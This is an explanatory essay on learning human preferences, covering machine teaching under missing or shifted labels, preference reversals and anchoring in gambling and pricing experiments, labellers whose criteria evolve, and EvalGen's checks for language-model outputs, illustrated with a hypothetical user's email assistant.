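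Devidze and colleagues are wary of this line of research because inferring a learner's inner state takes many queries and most of the results are theoretical. A quiz used only to decide whether to continue should need far fewer queries.

### Labels for half the pictures

Devidze and colleagues next gave the program labels for a random subset of the images, varying the number from all 160 down to 80. The program used the rule that made the fewest mistakes on those images as its teaching target, even though that might not be the true rule.

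How well this works depends on $\delta_2$, which here is the largest gap between any rule's error rate on the labelled images and its error rate on all of them. With a random sample that is large enough, the gap is probably small. The published bound on the student's error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, Q_{\max} + \delta_2}{Q_0(h^*)}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the highest starting score and $h^*$ is the true rule. With 67 equally likely rules, this comes to $\varepsilon + 67\,\delta_2$. It passes 100% as soon as one rule's error rate is off by 1.5 percentage points, which is very likely when half the labels are missing. On its face, then, the theorem promises almost nothing for the task in the simulation.

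The bound is looser than it needs to be. Near the end, the proof replaces the sum of all remaining scores with 1, even though teaching has driven most of them down by then. Keeping the sum, which the paper does not do, lets it cancel, so the student's error is at most $\varepsilon + \delta_2$ when all rules start out equal. If no rule's rate is off by more than 5 percentage points, the student's error is about 5% at worst. This tighter bound fits the simulations much better, since teaching stayed reliable as the labels disappeared.

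Missing labels can still make the lesson longer. In one constructed case, two images close to the boundary would have been enough, like the two prices on either side of a spending limit. Without those images the program needs six, and in other cases the number can grow without limit. To rule this out, Devidze and colleagues add two conditions. The first is that the labelled images include close stand-ins for the most useful ones, and that swapping an image for its stand-in rarely changes how a rule classifies it. The second is that the learning rate is below 1. The butterfly images met these conditions well enough.

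People like Ruth break the requirement that the labelled items be a random sample. If asked to label the emails she is sure of, she would label the easy ones and skip the doubtful ones, which lie near the line the assistant is trying to find. Suppose she labels the 80 easiest of 160 emails. A rule could get all of those right and all the others wrong, so $\delta_2$ could be as high as 50 points. Even when every email has a correct label, an assistant shouldn't treat the ones its owner chose to label as a fair sample of her inbox.

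### Students who see different things

The program and the student may also perceive the images differently. For example, the program might show a drab butterfly to make the student reject the rule "drab insects are moths". If the butterfly looks colourful to the student, they will keep the rule.

Devidze and colleagues model this by shifting each image's position on the map of features that the student uses. The bound on the student's error grows with each image in the lesson that a rule can label differently on the two maps. Each such image doubles the bound at a learning rate of 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. At a rate of 1, there is no bound. The theorem again requires stand-ins to behave like the originals, and it assumes that some rule fits every label on the program's own map. In the simulations, teaching still worked well.

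A teacher who knows which items the learner misjudges can avoid them. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* tests this on GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, because stronger models rarely made errors on the task. The model had to pick which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. With numbers whose divisibility it usually judged correctly, its error rate was often zero and never above 10%. When the numbers were chosen without regard to how well it judged them, its error rate could exceed 50% and sometimes reached 100%.

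Random shifts are a fairly easy test, though, because a student who has never noticed antennae misses the same clue every time, rather than seeing each moth slightly differently.

### When the students can ask

Balzan and colleagues simulate students with this kind of blind spot in a game based on *Guess Who?*. The teacher picks one of about 145 characters, each described by 15 yes-or-no features such as glasses or a hat. Ninety students in three groups try to identify the character, and each student is blind to five features. In each group, about nine in ten students share the same blind spots.

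The teacher knows the character and always answers truthfully, but can't tell which features each student sees or how many students have found the answer.

The simulation compares five ways of sharing the initiative, along with three teachers who keep going. An "adapted" clue is one the teacher chooses using experience of what each group can see. The figures are for teachers who have already taught 40 characters, over 300 rounds with one group each. A step is one clue or one question.

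| Who leads | Students who found the character | Rounds in which everyone did | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives clues | 81% | 72 | – |
| Teacher gives adapted clues | 91% | 40 | – |
| Students ask | 100% | 300 | 10.1 |
| Teacher gives clues, then students ask | 100% | 300 | 9.7 |
| Teacher gives adapted clues, then students ask | 100% | 300 | 9.1 |
| Teacher gives clues and carries on | 100% | 300 | 11.8 |
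| Teacher gives adapted clues and carries on | 100% | 300 | 11.9 |
| Teacher reveals every feature in order | 100% | 300 | 13.7 |

The teachers in the first two rows fail because they stop when they calculate that the students must know the answer. Adapting the clues raises the average, so a teacher who looked only at the average would think the lessons were improving, but it makes things worse for students with the less common blind spots. The share of these students who found the character fell from 32% to 14%, because the teacher had learned to give clues that suited everyone else. Among the majority, the share rose from 86% to 99%.

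When students could ask questions, those who were still unsure kept asking until they knew. In the first version of the study, from 2025, Balzan and colleagues concluded that these questions were necessary to reach every student. Their November 2026 revision added the three teachers who carry on, all of whom also reached every student, so questions are not the only remedy for stopping early.

Questions did save time, at 9.1 steps compared with nearly 12 for the teachers who kept giving clues past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. Part of that saving probably comes from how the comparison works, because after that point those teachers go through the remaining features in a fixed order, however unhelpful the next one may be. Choosing the extra clues more carefully might close some of the gap. Balzan and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of who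 takes the initiative.

### Where there is no answer key

A teacher needs an answer key to quiz the student, answer questions or teach for longer. The program can mark a quiz because it has labels for the quiz images, and Balzan's teacher can answer a question about a hat because the character either has one or doesn't.

Studies often give human teachers the right answers in advance. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) asked ten students and researchers to steer a search system towards a target word by answering yes or no to whether other words, chosen by the system, were relevant. Some people plan their answers, for instance by saying yes to a mediocre word because it will lead the system to better ones. A system that allowed for this did better than one that took every answer literally, and the difference was statistically significant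 after 12 questions.

The participants could plan because they were given the target word. In simulations, a system designed for teachers who plan did much worse with a teacher who answered each question without planning ahead. Peltola and colleagues accept that in more realistic searches the user may not know the goal exactly, and they leave that case to future work.

The models in this section fit Ruth if her preference is undiscovered. Until she finds out the right labels for the doubtful emails, she is like a program that has labels for only some of the images, except that the labels she lacks are not missing at random.

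If Ruth constructs her preference when asked, the mathematics doesn't apply. Devidze and colleagues define a rule's error as the share of items on which it disagrees with the true label. An email she has no view on has no true label yet, so a rule can't be wrong about it. Without errors to count, the program can't choose a target, measure progress or determine when to stop.

The forgiving learner would still reach a conclusion. Suppose Ruth labels 100 emails on which two rules disagree, and flips a coin for each answer. On average, one rule will get about eight more labels than the other, say 54 to 46. Anyone who looks at the count can see from the conflicting answers that something is wrong, whereas the robot's search for a price limit gave no such sign. But the odds between the two rules depend only on the difference in their counts. At a learning rate of one half, a lead of eight gives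 odds of 256 to 1, the same as if Ruth had labelled only eight emails and agreed with the same rule every time.

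## Gambles that people choose one way and price the other

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences as they answer comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) got people to rank the same two bets in opposite orders by asking them to choose between the bets and to price each one.

### A likely four dollars or an unlikely sixteen

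In one of their pairs, the safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

$$\text{safer bet: } 0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95$$

$$\text{long shot: } 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

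In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in pairs like this one. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody actually gambled. Anyone who attaches a fixed value to each bet should ask more for the one they would rather play.

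The students picked the safer bet about half the time, but they asked a higher price for the long shot in 88% of the pairs. Of the 173 students, 127 later priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had picked the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then varied the conditions. In the second experiment, people named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest price they would accept. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and only the last answer counted. Before giving it, they heard their first two answers.

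| Experiment | People | Price | Safer bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safer bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that bet. Reversals were less one-sided with buying prices, probably because people no longer overvalued the long shots. Selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different bets.

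The students seem to have cared which bet they got, even when they later reversed their choice. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the choices of the safer bet that they later reversed averaged 3.10, compared with 3.06 for those they stuck to.

Ordinary slips don't explain the pattern either. Suppose that every student does value one bet more, that a share $p$ of them favour the safer one, and that they make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which a student both chooses the safer bet and prices it higher, and $d$ the same for the long shot. Let $b$ be the share in which they choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and $c$ the opposite reversal. Whatever the two error rates are, it follows that

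$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment the right-hand side is 0.295. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.25, its value when $p$ is one half, so no value of $p$ fits. If $p$ were one half, the closest value, $b$ and $c$ should be equal, but they were 42.5% and 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 roulette players and urged them to resolve the conflict between their choices and their prices. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter showed them how their answers could cost them money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 7 dollars and the safer bet at 4, but would rather play the safer bet. The experimenter sells them the long shot for 7, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 4. They are now 3 dollars poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. The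 last two players refused to change anything, insisting that both answers were sincere. One player said that choosing and bidding "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reported the same effect among customers of a Las Vegas casino, not just students. Slovic gives one pair of bets as an example. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both have an expected value of nine chips. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

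### Economists try to get rid of the effect

These reversals were a problem for economics, which infers what people value from what they choose and what they pay. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. Economists therefore ran the new experiments. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and tested whether people were naming high prices out of a bargaining habit, but the reversals still occurred.

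Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs and still found many reversals. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent, but many remained. The reversals are therefore not caused by boredom or play money.

### Why a price draws attention to the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered a simple explanation. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the 16 dollars they could win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough, so the price stays too close to the prize. The safer bet needs hardly any adjustment. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

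Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found a way to check this, which Slovic describes. If someone priced the long shot at 7 dollars and the safer bet at 4, the researchers had that person choose between each bet and an amount of cash in between, such as 5 dollars. A person who takes the 5 dollars over the long shot has overpriced the long shot, judged by their own choices. A person who prefers the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot has circular preferences. Only 10% of reversals were circular, while overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two thirds.

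"Overpriced" here means only that the price is inconsistent with the choice. Slovic says explicitly that this doesn't make the choice the true preference.

The broader idea, *scale compatibility*, is that a feature gets more weight when the answer is on the same scale. A price is in dollars, so a prize in dollars counts for more. If that's right, prizes that are not money should produce fewer reversals, and the rate did fall from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free films. Reversals also occur when the options don't involve chance. Offered 1,600 dollars in a year and a half or 2,500 dollars in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

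Choosing has its own bias. In one study, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who thinks the more effective programme would be an even match at 40 million dollars presumably wouldn't choose it at its listed cost of 55 million. By that reasoning, only 4% of the people who filled in a figure favoured it. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people who have to choose look for a reason they can easily defend, such as saving more lives, while filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money, which is harder to do and to justify.

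Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed *query theory* to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. On their account, people value something by silently asking themselves questions one after the other, such as "why would I want this?" and "why wouldn't I?". The order matters because the first question brings up the most answers, which then interfere with answers to the next. Owners start with the reasons for having the object, while buyers start with the reasons against.

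To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts in order. On a scale from −1 (every negative thought first) to 1 (every positive thought first), sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. People may have made up some of these thoughts afterward to justify their price. The stronger evidence is that the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared when people had to begin with the question they would normally leave until later. The theory might also help explain why people overpriced the long shots so much when selling, since someone who imagines owning the ticket may think of the 16 dollars first.

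The usual reply to Slovic's claim that people construct such preferences is that they already have them, and that some ways of asking distort them. Anyone who makes that reply has to identify a way of asking that doesn't. Slovic describes another experiment in which 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Choosing may favor cleaner air because it sounds like the nobler reason, and pricing may favor the computer because computers have familiar prices, so neither question is obviously neutral. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who run such surveys should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, because they can't uncover an existing value and have to help build a defensible one.

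### A first price from a random number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that when people build their answers, the first can be close to arbitrary, and that people then keep later answers consistent with it.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a sum in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered 56 dollars on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered 16, although each of those groups had only about 11 people.

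The students were much more consistent about which product was worth more than about how much each was worth. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. So they brought a fixed ranking to the task, but not fixed amounts.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would certainly pay 5 dollars for an ordinary bottle of wine and certainly not 30, and has no view about the prices in between. If they are asked whether they would pay 25 dollars, almost anything may decide their answer. If they say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and any price they later name for a better bottle must be above 25 dollars. Ariely and colleagues point out that such a person could then pass every consistency test that economists use. Ruth was in much the same position with the car.

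Their other experiments mostly used an unpleasant noise, because it has no market price and people can try it before they name one. In one, 90 students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who started with the shortest noise asked $3.78 for it and worked up to $7.15 for the longest. Those who started with the longest asked $5.16 and worked down to $2.01 for the shortest. Each group sensibly asked more for longer noises, but for the same 300 seconds the first group wanted $5.56 and the second $3.65.

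The first number also influenced people more than later ones did. One group heard three different noises and considered payments of 10, then 50, then 90 cents for them, while another group considered the same sums in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three sums, and the latest was 90 cents for the first group and 10 cents for the second. The first group still asked for less, 45 cents compared with 63.

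The random number changed how much people charged to listen to the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, goes further and reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it.

Attempts to repeat the 2003 results have had mixed success. In 2010, a Swedish team found the effect again, though it was weaker among people who did well on a reasoning test. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none on how they valued lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the noise and got a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that people price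 gambles inconsistently with their choices is much stronger than the evidence that a random number can determine the first price they give.

### Does practice uncover a preference or produce one?

Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that the theory of rational choice can fail when researchers test it directly, and that economists keep it because no alternative does as much. According to his later discovered preference hypothesis, people find out what they preferred all along when they have enough practice and a good enough reason to care. The theory could therefore fail in the laboratory, where a student may be pricing a bet for the first time, and still be right about most of economic life.

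Some experiments support him. Chu and Chu, and later Grether and Cox (1996) in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, put people into markets where they repeated the task, saw the results and paid for inconsistency. Slovic, who thinks preferences are constructed, says these experiments eradicated the reversals. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that the later one reduced them. Knez and Smith, however, still observed reversals when they let people trade the bets. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals persisted but became about equally common in both directions. That at least is what we would expect if people have a preference and sometimes slip, because slips in the model above can't explain why reversals are more common in one direction.

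Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, is less impressed. He and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis in the years around 2000 and found that people often went on violating the standard theory of choice under risk after repeated practice for real money, sometimes in markets. (Reversals are only one of the ways to violate it.)

Even where practice removes the reversals, it is unclear what that proves. Someone who loses money each time their choice and their price disagree will learn to make the two agree, and could do so by changing either one. Bidders in an auction can also see what others offer, and Ariely and colleagues note that bidders in Grether and Cox's auctions adjusted their bids to the market price.

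A better test is to give people different starting points and then the same experience. If they are discovering a preference, the starting point should gradually stop mattering, but if they are constructing one, they may settle in different places. Ariely and colleagues ran this test with 53 students, who bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise. Some groups had first considered doing it for 10 cents and others for a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the 10-cent and dollar groups did not move toward each other. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Someone who saw only one group would have seen the bids settle on a price, but not that the price depended on the starting point.

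Nine rounds is not much practice, and nobody had priced the noise before. Given the later replications, it would be good to see this result repeated. Plott's hypothesis is more plausible for things people buy every week, and many researchers seem to accept some mixture of the two views. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle ground in which people construct preferences when they are new to something, and study how experience then makes those preferences more stable. Preferences formed this way would be real even though they did not exist beforehand.

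In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis but thought that people who give two conflicting answers can sometimes tell which is more truly theirs. In his example, a person on the way to a show has lost either the ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. Many people would buy one after losing cash but not after losing a ticket. When Kahneman asked about the lost ticket first and the cash second, people often switched to buying in both cases. When he asked in the other order, they stuck with buying. He took this to mean that they trusted their answer about cash more. He admitted that the observation was informal, and that some questions leave people dumbfounded when they see the conflict. Sugden doubts that there is a "true self" to consult.

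### Choosing the question for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's assistant is learning which supplier contracts she prefers. One contract will almost certainly save the company 400 dollars. Another has a one in three chance of saving 1,600 and will otherwise cost 200. If the assistant asks which she would rather sign, she may well say the first. If it asks what each contract is worth to her, she may well name a higher figure for the second. An assistant that asks only one kind of question will not detect the conflict, and will sign whichever contract ranks higher on that question. Developers who train a reward model also have to choose between these kinds of question when they ask raters for either comparisons or scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite these reversals among their reasons for doubting that such labels always record real preferences.

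The teacher in these experiments chose neither the bets nor the question, and both affected the answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic picked bets of nearly equal value because reversals are easy to produce when little separates the options. For one especially well-designed pair, 40 of 66 people reversed. An active learner is not designed to produce reversals, but it also selects comparisons whose outcome it can't predict, and Ruth's answers to those will often depend on how it asks. If the second contract had offered a one in three chance of saving 500 dollars, the format of the question would hardly have mattered.

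Asking both ways would at least reveal the conflict. The assistant could then show Ruth her two answers and let her decide which to stand by, as Kahneman suggests. It would have to do this gently. The roulette players' interviewer grew more and more insistent with those who wouldn't change their answers, and an answer Ruth gives just to end the conversation is no better than her first two.

Anchoring is harder to detect than guessing. If Ruth had been guessing at her limit for the car, evenly spaced questions would have revealed it. But if she says yes to the first price on a whim, remembers it, and answers the other questions to match, she will pass every consistency check, and the robot will learn a limit that she formed only when it asked.

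Changing the first question might reveal the problem. A company with many users could randomly start some of them at a low price and others at a high one, then check whether their limits differ. That would measure how much the opening question moves people on average, but not whether it moved Ruth. Starting her again at a different price a month later might show that, provided she has forgotten her first answers.

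## Labellers whose criteria change as they see more items

When people label the same items twice, the differences show how far their standards have moved. Kulesza and colleagues, who named concept evolution, had nine machine-learning experts label 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that, on average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels each.

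Slips could account for some of the disagreements. An expert who had a fixed standard and pressed the wrong button at random would need an error rate of about 10% in each session to produce 37 disagreements. The online workers in the price tasks of Suh and colleagues got 3.5% of their labels wrong, which would produce about 14. But web pages are harder to judge than prices, so the comparison doesn't rule out slips.

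The direction of the changes is better evidence. The researchers used a test of symmetry, which for a yes-or-no label compares how many pages went from yes to no with how many went from no to yes. Someone who makes accidental mistakes equally often in both sessions should produce about as many changes in each direction. With 37 changes, the split must be at least 25 to 12 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six of the nine experts changed significantly, so they had become either stricter or more lenient overall. The other three may only have made accidental mistakes, or they may have tightened the category in one place and loosened it in another, which the test would miss.

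These figures don't show when the change happened. An expert could have revised the category halfway through the first session, during the four weeks, or when they saw the pages again.

### Sorting pages into groups

An ordinary labelling tool lets people sort items into only two categories. In Amershi's example, someone labels pages as "cat" or "not cat". When a page selling cat posters turns up, they have to decide immediately whether it counts. If they change their mind fifty pages later, they have to remember that they saw poster pages and find them all again.

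Structured labelling keeps the two piles but lets people build groups inside them:

1. Clear cases go into groups such as "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat".
2. When a doubtful page turns up, the labeller starts a new group and gives it a tag, such as "cat poster", as a reminder of what made the page doubtful.
3. Later poster pages join that group, so they all get the same label for now. Lions and blogs can have groups of their own.
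4. Once the labeller has seen enough posters to decide, they can move the whole group to the other pile. They can also merge groups or split them.

A group can therefore hold undecided pages. The labeller still has to put the group in one pile or the other, but can reverse that choice in a single move. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages to help the labeller decide.

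Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study that compared structured with ordinary labelling. With structured labelling, people revised significantly more labels, labelled more consistently and said they preferred it. The extra revisions are probably a good sign, because people doing ordinary labelling also change their minds, as the nine experts did, but have no easy way to update the labels they gave to earlier pages.

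Greater consistency does not necessarily make labels better. Putting every poster in one group guarantees that the posters share a label, but the person might still reject that label on reflection. A model can learn the wrong rule from perfectly consistent labels, as the robot did with Ruth's price limit.

Simard and colleagues also suggest breaking a concept into parts, but they acknowledge that labelling the parts helps the teacher and not the learning algorithm. The teacher can also use the parts to show their decisions to colleagues. Amershi suggests that the groups could also help the learner, because developers could use them to design features or to check a model's accuracy on each group separately.

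Groups only help when the labeller changes their mind about a whole group. If they later decide that posters are fine but shops are not, they have to go through the poster group page by page. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) proposes a different tool for people who start without a fixed set of labels. The paper also criticises structured labelling for only letting people teach by labelling single items or groups, which means they can't always tell what the model has learned. For example, someone could move all the posters out of the cat pile and never find out that the model still accepts any page with "cat" in its title.

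### Leaving the definition until after the labelling

In large projects, the person who wants the category often doesn't do most of the labelling. Simard and colleagues describe the usual routine. This person writes guidelines, sends perhaps 50,000 examples to others to label, finds from the results that the guidelines were wrong, and starts again. A full round, including building and testing a model, typically takes weeks.

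Chang, Amershi and Kamar's (2017) system, Revolt, lets crowd workers start labelling before anyone has written detailed guidelines. It uses disagreements between workers to find where a category is ambiguous, and sorts the ambiguous items into groups of related ones. The category's owner can then decide which groups to include.

Suppose three people sort 1,000 pages and disagree about 60 of them, 40 posters and 20 lions. A majority vote would settle each page by whichever two people happened to agree, so some posters would count as cats and others would not, and the owner might never find out. If the disputed pages are grouped, the owner can decide whether posters count as cats and whether lions do.

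A common way to improve crowd labels is to screen out workers who do poor work. Chang and colleagues argue that screening does not help when the guidelines are incomplete, and that it can cause honest work to be rejected. Two careful people can read "about cats" differently, and dropping one of them removes the evidence that the phrase was unclear.

In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary crowd labelling. The extra money pays for groups that the owner can reuse. An owner who changes their mind about posters, for example, can reassign one group instead of collecting new labels. The versions of Revolt in which workers collaborated were both more accurate and cheaper than the non-collaborative ones.

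So the owner settles the target only after the labels have come in. This works as long as the workers disagree about the same items the owner is unsure about. If all three workers count botanical gardens as gardening, those items don't get their own group, and an owner who later wants to exclude them has to search for them.

### Grading the output of a language model

Developers who build products on language models face the same problem, but it arises faster. They may have thousands of outputs, so they write automatic checks that pass or fail each one. Some are short programs, and others are instructions to a second language model that grades the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* presents EvalGen, a mixed-initiative tool that Shreya Shankar and four colleagues built to make such checks agree with the developer's judgement.

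EvalGen starts by having GPT-4 suggest criteria in plain language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, EvalGen shows the developer one output at a time to mark as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades. Developers who would rather see some outputs before any criteria can start by grading at least five.

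The match depends on two numbers. *Coverage*, $c$, is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch. The *false failure rate*, $f$, is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. EvalGen combines them as

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

Checks that failed every output would have perfect coverage but an alignment of zero.

The researchers first tested the selection method without users. On descriptions of 100 Amazon products, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE, an automatic system that chooses criteria without human advice, caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of 84 calls between doctors and patients, the two systems tied, although EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. EvalGen needed 16 grades for each task. Two of the researchers had graded every output beforehand, so this test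 had a fixed target and could not show what happens when graders change their minds.

In the user study, nine people who build products with language models each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already processed 100 tweets. It had been told to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, describe them in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the task, and one switched to judging the mood of the tweets.

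Five of the nine labellers wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with the rule that every extracted entity had to be a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

The model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and a sixth participant had to rethink whether the version without the symbol was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. Of two others who had settled the question, one wanted Nike left out if it came from a hashtag, and the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the character "#" and so suited only the latter.

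Two people graded between 5 and 10 outputs before they saw any criteria. They found this useful, but one of them was still among the five who later changed their criteria.

### When old grades count against a new criterion

One participant mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. This would be good practice for a labeller with a fixed target, but here it gave EvalGen a judgement the participant no longer held and hid the change of mind from anyone who later checked the grades for contradictions. People who stick to an arbitrary first price also give answers that look consistent.

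Honest grades cause trouble too, because in EvalGen a good output is one that passes every criterion. Suppose someone grades ten outputs, four of which include a name taken from a hashtag. The grader approves the first two of those four, then decides that such names don't belong and marks the next two as bad. The other six outputs are good. A check that detects these names perfectly will catch both bad outputs, but it will also fail two of the eight that the grader approved, a false failure rate of 25%. EvalGen lets users limit this rate, and the researchers began their own test with a limit of 10%. With that limit, EvalGen would discard the one check that does what the grader now wants.

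The nine participants also rated how well the final checks matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 3.8 and ranged from 1 to 6. Changing criteria don't explain all of the mismatch, since participants also found some criteria, such as word count, hard to judge by eye, and GPT-4 sometimes misunderstood what participants meant. But a low rating is hard to interpret when the grades come from two different standards, because the check may be bad or may fit only the newer standard.

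### Two ways in which a criterion can depend on the outputs

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's behaviour and would have formed different criteria for a model that behaved differently. They compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme to reflect common errors, and to courts, where new cases keep testing the standard.

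Nine people are too few to establish that something is impossible. They volunteered because they were interested in who validates the validators, and most of them worked on a task the researchers supplied, with tweets that nobody's product depended on. A developer who has spent months with customers probably has firmer views about what makes a good output, although the hashtag case could surprise them too. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and that participants didn't have time for many rounds.

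In the hashtag example, the outputs revealed a case that the written rule didn't cover. Someone with more imagination could have thought of it in advance, and their answer would apply to any model. In the proper noun example, the rule already covered the case, but the participants wanted to relax it after seeing what the model did. They may have realised that the rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model.

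Relaxing the criterion would make comparisons over time misleading. Suppose a model returns three entities per tweet, and each has an 80% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. Then 51% of its outputs pass if all three entities must be proper nouns, and 90% pass if only most of them (at least two) must be. A developer who used the first rule in March and the second in April would see the pass rate rise from 51% to 90%, even though the model hadn't changed.

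The choice of items matters more here than it did for the price limit. If a labeller's target is fixed, an odd selection of items may waste some questions but doesn't change the target. But if people form their criteria from the items, the tool that selects the items also influences the criteria. EvalGen, for example, selects outputs partly using a running estimate of which ones are likely to be bad. A grader who sees six hashtags in the first ten outputs will probably develop a detailed policy on hashtags, and perhaps none on invented facts.

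### A hundred emails and a change of mind

Suppose Ruth labels 100 emails for her assistant. Twenty of them, spread evenly through the pile, chase a reply without inventing a deadline. She labels these chasers fine in the first 40 emails. Then her standard tightens and she labels the rest pushy, which makes 8 fine and 12 pushy. Her views on the other 80 emails don't change. The assistant could deal with the early labels in three ways.

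| Labels the assistant uses | Chasers marked pushy | Labels available | Extra judgements from Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 of 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Only those after the change | 12 of 12 | 60 | 0 |
| All, after Ruth revisits the early ones | 20 of 20 | 100 | up to 40 |

If the assistant keeps all the mixed labels, what it learns from them depends on its learning method. A learner that crosses out every rule that conflicts with a label will have no rule for chasers left. One that goes by the majority will call chasers pushy, which is what Ruth now wants, but only because she changed her mind early enough. If she had changed it after email 60, the labels would have been 12 fine and 8 pushy, and the assistant would have learned the standard she had abandoned. In either case, the forgiving learner described earlier, at a learning rate of one half, would give 16 times as much weight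 to the standard that matched more labels.

A learner that estimates probabilities will put the chance that a chaser is pushy at 60%, which matches neither of Ruth's standards. Hiding an email that Ruth needs is worse than showing one she dislikes, so the assistant might hide only messages that are at least 80% likely to be pushy. It would then show every chaser, as her first standard required.

*Keeping only the late labels* gives the right answer about chasers but discards 32 sound labels. That loss can matter for rare kinds of email. If only two of the 100 emails are charity appeals, there is a 16% chance that both are among the first 40, which would leave the assistant with no example of one. The assistant also has to know when the criteria changed. If it discards only the first 20 emails, four chasers labelled under the old criteria remain, and its estimate for chasers is 75%, still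 below the threshold for hiding them.

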